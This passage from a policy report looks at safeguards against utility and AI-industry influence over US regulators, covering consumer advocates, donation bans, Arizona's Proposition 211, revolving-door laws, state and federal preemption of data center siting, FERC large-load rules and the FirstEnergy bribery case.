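Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had abolished its consumer advocate. Georgia seems to be an exception. It created an office in 1981, but RMI reports that, according to state senators, budget cuts ended it in 2008. A recent bill to bring it back did not pass. When Georgia Power proposed its huge expansion in 2025, households had no such office to represent them. The commission's staff came closest to filling that role, but it dropped its objections nine days before the vote.

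A legislature can also weaken an advocate without closing the office, as Florida's did by limiting how long its advocate could serve. Some offices have more secure funding. Ohio pays for its advocate's office through a fee on utilities, and a nine-member board chooses its head. By its own estimate, the office has saved customers $29 for every dollar it spent. Advocates can answer expert witnesses but have no means of detecting bribes, and Ohio's did not prevent the state's worst recent scandal, in which prosecutors charged the utility FirstEnergy with bribing politicians to install a friendly lobbyist as head of the commission and to bail out its nuclear plants.

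More decisions are also now made without a hearing. Katz and Schneider found that advocates spend more time in working groups, task forces and legislative hearings, which are hard for a small staff to cover. Georgia's commission staff approve data center contracts without a commission vote. Alabama's new data center rules require more disclosure but still let large projects through without a vote, according to Pillion (2026), in *Alabama Sets Stricter Data Center Rules. But There's a Loophole*.

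In December 2025 Arizona's commission approved a private agreement between Tucson Electric Power and the developers of a data center complex called Project Blue. Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes objected that the agreement lets the utility and the developers set rates between themselves (*Attorney General Kris Mayes Contests Utility Regulators Hasty Approval*). She later appealed, arguing that the state constitution gives that power to the commission alone. If she wins, large customers' rates in Arizona will have to go back through a process in which other parties can object.

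Planning boards and purchasing offices have no equivalent of the consumer advocate. A state could let its advocate's office appear at county hearings on large data centers and at least check what a tax abatement would cost. School districts and cities sign so many small software contracts that an advocate could examine only the largest.

### Bans on political gifts

Mississippi, Georgia and Alabama bar regulated companies from giving to candidates for the utility commission, according to Floodlight. New Orleans, whose city council regulates the local Entergy company, adopted a similar ban for council members in 2022.

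Alabama's ban doesn't seem to have kept industry money out. In Floodlight's ten-year count, Alabama's commissioners took the most from utilities and oil and gas interests, followed by Louisiana's. The ban probably doesn't cover donors such as fuel suppliers, which have a stake in the commission's decisions but aren't regulated by it. In Louisiana, the largest group of donors was the lawyers and lobbyists who appear before the commission, who gave just under $1 million in ten years. A ban on gifts from utilities alone wouldn't have stopped those donations.

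Gift bans cannot stop outside spending either, because companies have a constitutional right to pay for their own campaign advertising. Georgia's ban was in force in 2026 when unnamed donors funded millions of dollars of outside support for Josh Tolbert.

Where politicians appoint the commissioners, a company can donate to the politicians instead. Virginia's legislature chooses the three judges who run the state's utility commission. Writing for a watchdog group, Green (2026) reports in *Dominion is top donor to lawmakers who picked the judges deciding* that two of the three judges now considering the sale of the utility Dominion were chosen by lawmakers whose top donor is Dominion. A large utility will usually be a big donor in its own state, so this doesn't show that the judges favor the company, but it does show why a ban on gifts has to cover legislators and governors as well as commissioners.

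In *Why states should prohibit utility political contributions* (Center for Growth and Opportunity), Van Orden argues for such a ban, citing mainly the rise in allowed returns after the federal ban ended in 2005.

Even a broad ban on gifts from utilities would not cover AI firms. Data center supporters put more than $30 million into Florida campaigns in 2026, including more than $6 million to boost Byron Donalds, the Republican nominee for governor (Garcia 2026, *Data center interests have put $30 million into Florida campaigns*). Florida's governor appoints its utility commissioners. A state could extend its ban to any company that has asked a utility for 100 megawatts or more, the threshold for Georgia's special contract rules. The utility would already have a list of these customers.

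Bans fit public purchasing better, because there the AI firm is the company seeking the contract. Pay-to-play rules punish a gift by taking away the giver's government business. Under a federal rule for investment advisers, a firm that gives more than a small sum to an official who helps choose a public pension fund's advisers can't earn fees from that fund for two years. If a city applied a similar rule to AI vendors, a vendor with a $500,000 contract would have little reason to give a mayoral candidate $1,000.

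The best evidence for this kind of rule comes from Lithuania, whose ban on donations covered all companies, so nobody could avoid it by giving through a supplier. An American rule would have to cover executives, their families and the vendor's lobbyists to have a similar effect. For zoning, one model is Los Angeles's ban on gifts from developers with projects awaiting approval, which would apply to data center developers without any change.

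### Arizona's donor disclosure law

In 2014 Arizona Public Service, the state's largest electric company, spent $10.7 million to elect two Republicans to the utility commission, This Is Tucson reports. Three years later the commission approved a 4.5 percent rate increase. The company did not disclose the spending until 2019, because state law let it route the money through other groups. Arizona already offered public funding to commission candidates, so they could run without the utility's help, but the utility could still spend on whomever it liked.

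Arizona voters passed Proposition 211 in 2022 with 72 percent of the vote. Any group that spends more than $50,000 on advertising and similar costs in statewide races, or $25,000 in other races, must trace its large donations to their original source and name everyone who gave more than $5,000. Its advertisements must also list its three largest donors. The state's Clean Elections Commission adopted the first detailed rules in August 2023 (*Clean Elections Adopts First Rules on Campaign Spending Law*, 2023).

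Opponents filed three lawsuits within months of the vote. In the main one, two conservative groups and two anonymous donors argued that disclosure would expose donors to harassment and discourage them from speaking. Arizona's Supreme Court upheld the law in 2026 but let these plaintiffs try to prove that they deserve an exemption, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Major Victory for Election Transparency as Arizona Disclosure Law is Upheld*. The center helped write the law and defends it in court, but a reporter interviewed by KJZZ (2026) gave much the same account of the ruling.

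The 2024 election was the first full test of the disclosure rules. Arizona Agenda's *The dark money nesting doll* found that the notices on advertisements worked. For example, drivers could read on a campaign sign that a group with a bland name was relying on money from an heir to the Walmart fortune. The detailed reports were less useful. One group's report named GatorPAC LLC as the source of $50,000, but finding out who was behind GatorPAC required a search of federal records.

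The $5,000 threshold leaves a bigger gap. A group can raise $100,000 from 20 executives, at $5,000 each, without naming any of them. The law also exempts businesses that spend their own income, according to *Arizona Voters Approve Increased Independent Expenditure Disclosure*, a law firm's summary. That exemption matters less because a company that buys an advertisement itself usually has to put its name on it. The law is also weak in small local races. A developer who spent $24,000 on one county board contest and nothing on others would stay under the spending threshold for disclosure, and that might be more than either candidate spent.

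Unlike a ban on gifts from regulated companies, this law applies to anyone who pays for campaigning, so it would cover an AI firm. If Georgia had had the same law in 2026, Powering Georgia's Future would have had to name the donors behind its only listed backer, and voters would have known whether the money came from data center companies. Disclosure might discourage some gifts, though a company that expects to gain hundreds of millions of dollars could decide to accept the bad publicity. Nobody seems to have tested whether disclosure changes what commissioners decide.

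### Paying for citizens to take part

A state can also pay private groups to argue for customers. Wisconsin's legislature created a Citizens Utility Board in 1979, and the board became a private nonprofit after a US Supreme Court ruling. According to RMI, the state's commission has been able since 2021 to authorize up to $900,000 a year for the board, paid by private utilities. That is less than half of what one Wisconsin utility would gain each year from the higher return on equity it is requesting. California's commission repays groups whose evidence contributes substantially to a decision, so they have to raise the money first and may never get it back.

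No study has measured the effect of this funding as Fremeth and colleagues did for advocates. A case in Louisiana, which isn't on their list of states with an advocate, suggests what citizen groups can do. Entergy wants to build seven more gas plants for Meta's data center there, and it relies on Meta's own figures for investment, jobs and electricity demand. Three groups, including the Alliance for Affordable Energy, asked for the records behind those figures, and a judge ordered Meta to hand them over, although the commission doesn't regulate Meta.

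Meta said that its methods were trade secrets and appealed to the full commission. On August 12, 2026, the commissioners let Meta withhold the information, according to Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Commission rules Meta can withhold critical data center information* (2026). The alliance is a party to the case and dislikes the ruling, but it got as far as it did because rate cases let the parties demand evidence from one another. A stronger rule would protect real trade secrets by having an independent expert check a customer's forecast confidentially.

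Local hearings could use the same idea. A county could charge a data center developer a fee and give the money to residents to hire their own engineer, who could check the water study before the vote. A $50,000 fee on a $1 billion project would be 0.005 percent of the cost.

### Who pays for a utility's politics

When a commission counts a utility's lobbying as an operating cost, customers pay for it. If the hypothetical utility described earlier spent $1 million on lobbying and included that in its rates, bills would rise by a little over 1 percent. Colorado, Connecticut and Maine passed laws in 2023 to stop utilities from charging customers for lobbying, and Floodlight reported that Louisiana's commission was looking into how much political spending belongs in rates.

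Such a ban is fairer to customers but may not reduce the spending, since shareholders can pay for lobbying out of profits. Customers' money can also reach politics through consultants. For example, a utility's legal fees in a rate case are normally a legitimate cost that customers pay, and the lawyers can donate part of their income to commissioners. These bans have no effect on AI firms, which fund their political activity from their own businesses, and they have little use outside utility regulation.

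### Waiting periods before industry jobs

Many states restrict what officials can do after they leave office, usually by barring them from representing private interests before their old agency for a year or more. The theory is that regulators have less reason to please the industry if they can't quickly profit from their connections after leaving.

In *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, Law and Long compared electricity prices before and after states restricted commissioners from taking utility jobs, using the fact that states adopted these laws in different years. Industrial customers' prices fell for a while, but household and commercial prices didn't change. If the hope of a job had been making commissioners generous to utilities, the laws should have lowered all prices, and for longer.

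Revolving door laws may also have drawbacks. *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that commissioners in states with such laws were less likely to go on to private-sector jobs, but had less expertise and served shorter terms. The laws may not have caused these differences, because states that adopt them may differ in other ways. For example, a scandal may have driven out experienced people. A similar problem appears in state legislatures, where about a tenth of members eventually become lobbyists. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues) found that fewer new candidates run for the legislature after a state passes such a law.

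Losing experienced regulators could help utilities. Fremeth and colleagues found that a utility was about six percentage points less likely to have a rate review when its commissioners were substantially more experienced than average. They suggest that experienced commissioners monitor companies more closely, so utilities keep their costs down.

Tricia Pridemore went from Georgia's utility commission to the data center company DC BLOX. She had lost a race for Congress earlier in 2026 (Sanders, 2026, *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait*). A waiting period that covers only regulated companies would not have applied to her move. To cover a case like hers, a state would have to extend the waiting period to the utilities' large customers.

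It might work better to require commissioners to disclose job talks as soon as they begin and to stay out of any case that affects the prospective employer. This would address the conflict of interest while it can still influence a vote, and leave commissioners free to take the job afterward. The rule also suits purchasing officers, since vendors may want to hire them.

### Private contacts with commissioners

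Louisiana's commissioners don't have to keep a record of their private talks with utilities, while many other states ban such talks or require officials to report them. One regulatory lawyer told Floodlight that utilities sound out commissioners before filing a proposal, so that "by the time it gets filed, it's half litigated."

In August 2025, Louisiana's commission approved Entergy's plan for power plants and lines to serve Meta's data center. Two days earlier, according to WBHM's *Tracked changes* (2026), an Entergy vice president had emailed a draft motion to Commissioner Foster Campbell, a Democrat. The commission's lawyer read it into the record almost word for word as Campbell's own, including a passage about Campbell's life.

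The same executive wrote a motion for a power line to serve a Hyundai steel mill. Edits in the file show that the executive replaced "maintaining affordable rates" with "ensuring cost-based, affordable rates". A utility critic told WBHM that the new phrase might influence a court deciding who pays for such projects.

Parties to lawsuits often draft orders for judges. Commissioner Davante Lewis said that he also receives draft language and checks facts with the parties, but he objected to a utility writing the praise and the reasons. The drafts meet the part of Carpenter and Moss's test that asks whether the industry acted to shape the decision. They don't prove that Entergy changed any votes, since commissioners might have supported the projects anyway. If Entergy had been required to file its drafts publicly, opponents could have challenged the wording before the vote.

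Rules on private contacts with regulators would cover AI firms if they applied to anyone with a stake in a case, but they don't normally cover private deals between the parties. In April 2024 Entergy asked Louisiana's commission to approve a storm protection plan costing nearly $2 billion, four months earlier than scheduled. Big industrial customers, including Chevron and ExxonMobil, had objected. Shortly before the meeting, they dropped their opposition in return for a deal that moved millions of dollars of the cost to households and smaller businesses. Two of the five commissioners asked for a delay but lost.

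A data center company could make the same kind of deal with a utility. The best protection would be a minimum wait, perhaps 30 days, between any settlement and the vote, so that the customers who would pay more could respond.

Local officials need different rules because developers often approach them long before there is a case. A county could publish a log of officials' meetings with developers, including meetings held before an application is filed. Many purchasing offices already ban contact with bidders during a competition, but a ban that begins with the request for bids could easily miss an earlier meeting like the one AllHere's consultant arranged with Los Angeles school officials.

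### Independent technical staff

A commission with good engineers and accountants can check a utility's forecasts for itself. Yet Fremeth and colleagues found that commissions with more staff per resident didn't allow significantly lower returns. This is a weak test because the number of employees doesn't show what they know or whether they can speak freely.

An advocate's independence may matter more than the size of a commission's staff. The Georgia commission's staff had the expertise to find fault with Georgia Power's request, but settled anyway. Staff normally work for the commissioners, so a commission that wants a settlement can usually get one. An advocate answers to someone else and can appeal the result. If a state can afford either an advocate's office or a larger commission staff, but not both, the evidence favors the advocate.

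Specialist staff can still help oversee AI firms by testing whether a data center will use the power it has requested, but most counties and school districts can't afford such staff.

### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | How it works | Strength of evidence | Known way around it | Bodies it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer advocate | A public office argues for households | Moderate: returns on equity about 0.45 points lower | Deals made outside hearings, budget cuts | Utility commissions |
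| Ban on gifts from regulated companies | Cuts off direct gifts to regulators or the politicians who appoint them | Moderate to weak: returns rose after a federal ban ended | Outside spending, lawyers, large customers | Utility commissions |
| Ban on gifts from contractors and developers | Donors lose the contract or can't give while a decision is pending | Good in Lithuania, untested for AI | Gifts from executives and suppliers | Purchasing offices, councils |
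| Donor disclosure | Names the original source of campaign money | Good on openness, none on decisions | Gifts of $5,000 or less, cheap local races | Any elected body |
| Funding for citizen groups | Pays for experts and lawyers | Single cases only | Commissioners overrule requests for evidence | Utility commissions, perhaps zoning boards |
| Ban on charging customers for politics | Shareholders pay for lobbying | None on decisions | Profits, consultants' fees | Utility commissions |
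| Waiting periods | Delay industry jobs | Weak, with signs of harm | Jobs with companies the rule doesn't cover | Utility commissions, purchasing offices |
| Private-contact rules | Ban or publish talks about a case | Single cases only | Settlements, talks before a case begins | All |
| Technical staff | Check the company's claims | Weak: larger staffs didn't lower returns | Commissioners can tell staff to settle | All, if they can afford it |
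| On-cycle elections | More people vote | Strong on turnout, mixed on decisions | Votes weighted by acreage | Councils, school boards, power boards |
| Elected commissioners | Voters judge utility policy separately | Moderate on household prices | Obscure decisions about sharing costs | Utility commissions |
| Limits on nondisclosure agreements | Residents learn of projects earlier | Untested | Taking the project to another county | Zoning boards, councils |
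| AI reviews and council votes on purchases | Someone outside the buying department can say no | Interviews and single cases | Free pilots, contracts just under the limit | Purchasing offices |

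## Does moving the decision to a higher or more expert body help

These safeguards all leave a decision with the body that already makes it. Preemption goes further by letting a higher level of government override or remove a lower one's power to decide. Some people hope that a state agency or federal regulator would be harder for AI firms to influence than a county board of part-time members, but the evidence is mixed. Expert bodies have ruled against the biggest technology companies, but one of the worst recent scandals in American utility regulation involved the speaker of Ohio's House and an appointed commission chair who knew the field well.

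### One approval or ten

A state decision makes most sense for projects that cross county lines. Suppose a power line has to cross ten counties, and each has an 80 percent chance of approving it. If the counties decide independently, the chance that all ten say yes is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or 11 percent, although each county probably favors the line. Many states therefore have a siting board, a state body that approves large power lines and power plants and can often overrule the counties along the route.

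A data center is different because it needs only one county. If ten counties have suitable land and each has just a 20 percent chance of approving, the chance that at least one says yes is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

A developer in that position would do worse before a single state board that approved half of all projects. But if local opposition cut each county's chance of approval to 5 percent, the chance of finding a willing county would fall to 40 percent, and the state board would be the better option. Developers should therefore want preemption more as local refusals become more common. The real odds are harder to calculate, because officials in neighboring counties read about each other's fights and don't decide independently.

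### What a bigger body gains and loses

A state agency can hire engineers, statehouse reporters may cover it, and one set of rules is easier for a developer to learn than fifty. South Dakota has no very large data centers, but the South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) already briefs legislators on their water use and their effect on household bills. Few counties could produce such a memo before their first developer arrived.

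State officials also answer to more people than just a project's neighbors. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) describes how housing advocates had some success persuading states to limit local refusals of new homes. They turned to the states because local governments have strong reasons to refuse new homes, while state legislators tend to favor growth.

The main objection is that one body is cheaper to influence than many, which is why Laffont and Martimort wanted to divide oversight among several regulators. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft control most of the world's largest data centers, according to the South Dakota memo. Each can keep lobbyists in a state capital, where it will have business every year. AI firms already spend much of their political money on state and federal races.

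A higher body's mistakes also affect more people. If one cooperative's tariff leaves its other customers to cover $6 million a year for a data center, only those customers are affected. The same error in a statewide rule covering twenty such data centers would cost other customers $120 million a year. A good statewide rule also reaches more people, so this is an argument about risk more than about capture.

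Residents also lose their say. Voters in Festus could vote out their council members at the next election, while siting board members are mostly appointees or officials with other jobs. A state body isn't necessarily more visible, since few Americans can name even their state's utility regulator.

### States pull in both directions

West Virginia's House Bill 2014 is a clear example of preemption. Governor Patrick Morrisey proposed the bill and signed it in April 2025. It bars counties and cities from using zoning or other local rules to limit large data centers that the state certifies, or the private power grids that serve them.

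States have gone further with wind and solar power. A 2020 New York law lets a state office set aside local rules that it finds unreasonably burdensome for large renewable projects. Since late 2024, developers in Michigan have been able to take large wind, solar and battery projects to the state utility commission if a local government rejects them. Support for local control often depends on the type of project. Many environmentalists supported these laws, and many now defend towns' right to refuse data centers.

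Most of the recent state bills on data centers would restrict them. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, tracked 473 bills for an environmental justice group. About 11 percent would have created or increased incentives, compared with 32 percent of the bills in an earlier count. By the end of July, 47 had passed. Of these, 16 imposed new regulations and nine cut back incentives. Some of the bills would strengthen local zoning, for example by supplying model ordinances. Reason reports that a growing number of governors have issued executive orders against data centers, and it expects states to give developers little help.

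In June 2026, moving decisions about data centers from towns to states would probably have helped developers. Collins (2026), in *As data center worries grow, here is every US state*, reported that month that state bills were struggling while towns and councils were winning. Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (2026) describes a plan in Maine to pause projects over 20 megawatts while officials studied their effects. The legislature voted for the plan, but the governor vetoed it in April 2026.

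Texas may soon test whether moving the decision to a higher body helps. In June 2026, San Marcos became the first city in the state to exclude data centers through zoning, and state senator Paul Bettencourt promised to challenge the ban (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*). Meanwhile, the state's utility commission has softened its proposed rules for developers. In March it proposed a nonrefundable fee for connecting to the grid and deadlines for starting to use power, but the final rules dropped the fee and extended the deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Commissions often change a draft after reading comments, and developers may have had good arguments, so the change alone is weak evidence of capture.

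### Washington's rules for large loads

Utilities and states have traditionally decided how a big customer connects to the grid. On October 23, 2025, the US Energy Department asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, to write rules for connecting such large loads promptly. Husch Blackwell's *FERC Issues Show Cause Orders to All Six RTOs/ISOs* reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the request. The proposal drew more than 3,500 pages of public comments, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions* (2026).

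FERC didn't write a single national rule. On June 18, 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose better ones. Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026) sets out the division of power:

- **FERC claims** the terms of interstate transmission service for large loads, the studies that come before a connection, and the cost of the grid upgrades.
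- **States keep** retail prices, the choice of who may sell power to a data center, and decisions on where anyone builds one.

One proposed reform would require the utility or other buyer of transmission service for a large load, such as a data center, to pay a minimum amount based on the capacity it requests. Grid owners would subtract that payment from what they charge everyone else. If a grid owner needs $500 million a year and the minimum payment for a data center is $30 million, the other customers would pay $470 million, even if the data center used less power than expected. But FERC leaves it to the states to stop costs from shifting among retail customers, so a state commission could still make households pay part of the $30 million.

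FERC's orders to electric grid operators fell short of what the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

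FERC has also blocked a rule that would have been hard on data centers. In October it rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to large customers that don't supply their own capacity. It found that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The ruling helped data center owners, but it also helped states that want to keep that authority.

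In response to the June orders, five grid operators proposed changes that Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, calls sweeping reforms. PJM would study requests from large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review, while other operators emphasized flexible demand, customers who bring their own power, and clearer costs (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC still has to rule on the proposals.

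### Federal land and federal preemption

Local zoning has little force on federal land. President Biden told agencies in January 2025 to lease federal sites for AI data centers, and President Trump replaced that order in July 2025 with one that also speeds up federal permits. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites that month, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. AI firms had asked for similar measures, including OpenAI, which proposed economic zones with faster permits in early 2025. A data center on federal land still needs power, and often water, from outside, so state and local bodies keep some influence over it.

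Congress could also limit local zoning, as it did for cell phone towers in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Cities kept their zoning power, but they could no longer ban wireless service or reject a tower over radio emissions that met federal limits. A similar law for data centers might let a county regulate noise but not refuse every project. Senator Tom Cotton has proposed a narrower bill, which would loosen federal rules for data centers that supply their own power. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have instead proposed a national moratorium. Bernard found that no federal data center bill had become law by the end of July.

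### FirstEnergy and House Bill 6

In 2018 the Ohio utility company FirstEnergy wanted a public bailout for two aging nuclear plants owned by a subsidiary. The state legislature could provide one by adding a charge to electricity bills across the state, which no county board could do. The company spent about $60 million supporting Larry Householder, a Republican legislator, much of it through a nonprofit that didn't have to name its donors. The money helped Householder elect allies and become speaker of the Ohio House in January 2019.

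That month FirstEnergy also paid $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo, a veteran utility lawyer and lobbyist. Weeks later Governor Mike DeWine appointed him to chair the state's utility commission, after he had passed a screening by the council that nominates commissioners.

House Bill 6 became law in July 2019. It contained a $1 billion rescue for the nuclear plants, subsidized two old coal plants and weakened the state's clean energy rules. Prosecutors allege that Randazzo helped to draft and promote the bill. Opponents tried to force a referendum, and Householder's side ran a dirty tricks campaign to stop them. The opponents did not collect enough signatures.

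In November 2019 the commission also dropped a requirement that FirstEnergy's Ohio utilities file a rate case in 2024. Far fewer people noticed this than the nuclear rescue.

The FBI arrested Householder in July 2020. A judge blocked the nuclear charge just before customers were due to start paying it, and the legislature repealed it in 2021, but the coal subsidies lasted until 2025. ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026) gives the position of most defendants in June 2026:

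| Who | Part in the case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Larry Householder | Ran the scheme | 20 years in prison |
| Matt Borges, lobbyist | Helped to defeat the repeal campaign | Five years in prison |
| Two other operatives | Took part in the scheme | Cooperating, awaiting sentence |
| A fifth defendant | Pleaded not guilty | Died before trial |
| Sam Randazzo | Received $4.3 million | Died while facing state and federal charges |
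| Chuck Jones, former chief executive, and Michael Dowling, former top lobbyist | Accused of arranging the payment to Randazzo | Mistrial in March 2026, new charges in June |
| FirstEnergy | Admitted funding the scheme | $230 million penalty in 2021 |

Householder and Borges are the only people who have gone to prison over the law (Kowalski, *Supreme Court won’t hear appeal in Ohio utility bribery case*). The Supreme Court turned down their appeals in April 2026. Householder's lawyer said the former speaker would go back to seeking a presidential pardon (WOSU, *Supreme Court denies appeal of Larry Householder's conviction*, 2026).

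Jones and Dowling deny bribery. Their lawyers argue that Randazzo wasn't a public official when FirstEnergy paid the money, and a former lieutenant governor testified that both executives were still backing someone else for the job. Jurors deliberated for nine days without agreeing. The new state charges include bribery and conspiracy, which the Ohio Attorney General says are only allegations. News From The States' *FirstEnergy public corruption trial begins* notes that the two also face a federal indictment from January 2025.

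Few cases come closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than FirstEnergy's, because the company has admitted the industry action, which is usually hard to prove. FirstEnergy spent about $65 million to win $1 billion, or roughly $15 for each dollar spent. The law was front-page news in Ohio, but press coverage didn't stop it, partly because reporters couldn't trace the money. Randazzo's expertise came from a career spent around the companies the commission regulates. The legislature has 132 members, but FirstEnergy concentrated on the one who controlled which bills the House voted on.

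Federal investigators acted in Ohio when the state's own institutions had not. This supports having several levels of government watch one another, whichever level makes the decision. It also means that comparing levels by their number of scandals is misleading, because the FBI is more likely to investigate a $60 million scheme in a state capital than a $20,000 favor in a rural county. Influence at the local level may therefore go undetected more often.

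### Commissions that refused Amazon and Google

In July 2025, five years after Householder's arrest, the same Ohio commission ruled against Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which had wanted easier terms for data centers. It ordered AEP Ohio, the utility that serves the Columbus area, to charge new data centers for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. A data center that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 60 must pay for 85. Requests for power in AEP Ohio's territory then fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000, which suggests that many of the requests had been speculative.

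Cities near Columbus had been offering long property tax abatements to the same companies. The commission was stricter than the cities, but it was deciding a different question. A city council that grants an abatement gains a building and some tax revenue, and it isn't responsible for the electricity bills of everyone else in the region.

FERC had made a similar decision in November 2024. Amazon wanted to take more power directly from a Pennsylvania nuclear plant next to its data center campus, which local officials had allowed. Two utility groups objected that the deal could shift up to $140 million a year in grid costs to other customers, and FERC rejected the deal 2 to 1. Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen, later agreed to send the power over the grid instead.

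AEP, the parent company of AEP Ohio, opposed the technology companies in both cases. An expert body can refuse Amazon more easily when a large utility has hired lawyers and engineers to argue the other side. These decisions are weak evidence of what a commission does when the utility and the AI firm want the same thing, as they have in Louisiana and Georgia.

### Three changes at once

Moving a rezoning decision from a county board to a state board changes how many people are watching, how much the officials know, and how many bodies a developer has to persuade or can choose from. These changes can work against each other. The state board will probably understand a water study better, but fewer neighbors may attend a hearing two hundred miles away. A developer that used to play ten counties off against one another now has only one board to persuade, but a refusal there ends its search within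 that state.

States can change one of these features without changing the others. A model zoning ordinance, or an engineer paid for by the developer, gives a county more expertise and leaves the decision with the county. Pima County's limit on secrecy agreements increases only visibility. If the problem is ignorance or secrecy, these remedies are less drastic than preemption and let residents keep their vote.

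The case for moving a decision to another body is stronger when the problem is the number of bodies involved, as with the power line, or when one town's decision harms people who can't vote there. For example, a data center in one state can raise transmission costs, and therefore electricity bills, in another. Noise beside a school is a weaker reason for a transfer because it mostly affects local people.

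### Laws that could settle it

Researchers could learn most by comparing data center projects in West Virginia with similar ones in states that have given counties model ordinances but left them in charge. For each project, they would record what the developer first requested, what the officials' own engineers advised, and the final terms on noise, water and taxes. If West Virginia's terms were consistently worse for residents on comparable sites, moving decisions away from counties probably helped developers. There may be too few projects for a firm answer before the late 2020s.

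Michigan offers a faster test, though on wind and solar power. Its state commission hears some projects that local governments have already refused, so researchers can compare how the two bodies judged the same proposal. These cases will tend to involve determined developers and angry neighbors, so they are a limited guide to ordinary projects.

FERC's rulings on the grid operators' plans will be the main evidence on power costs. Ohio's 85 percent rule is a rough benchmark for how much a state commission can demand. If FERC accepts much weaker guarantees that both data center owners and utilities support, it will have proved easier to influence than a state commission on the question that matters most for household bills.
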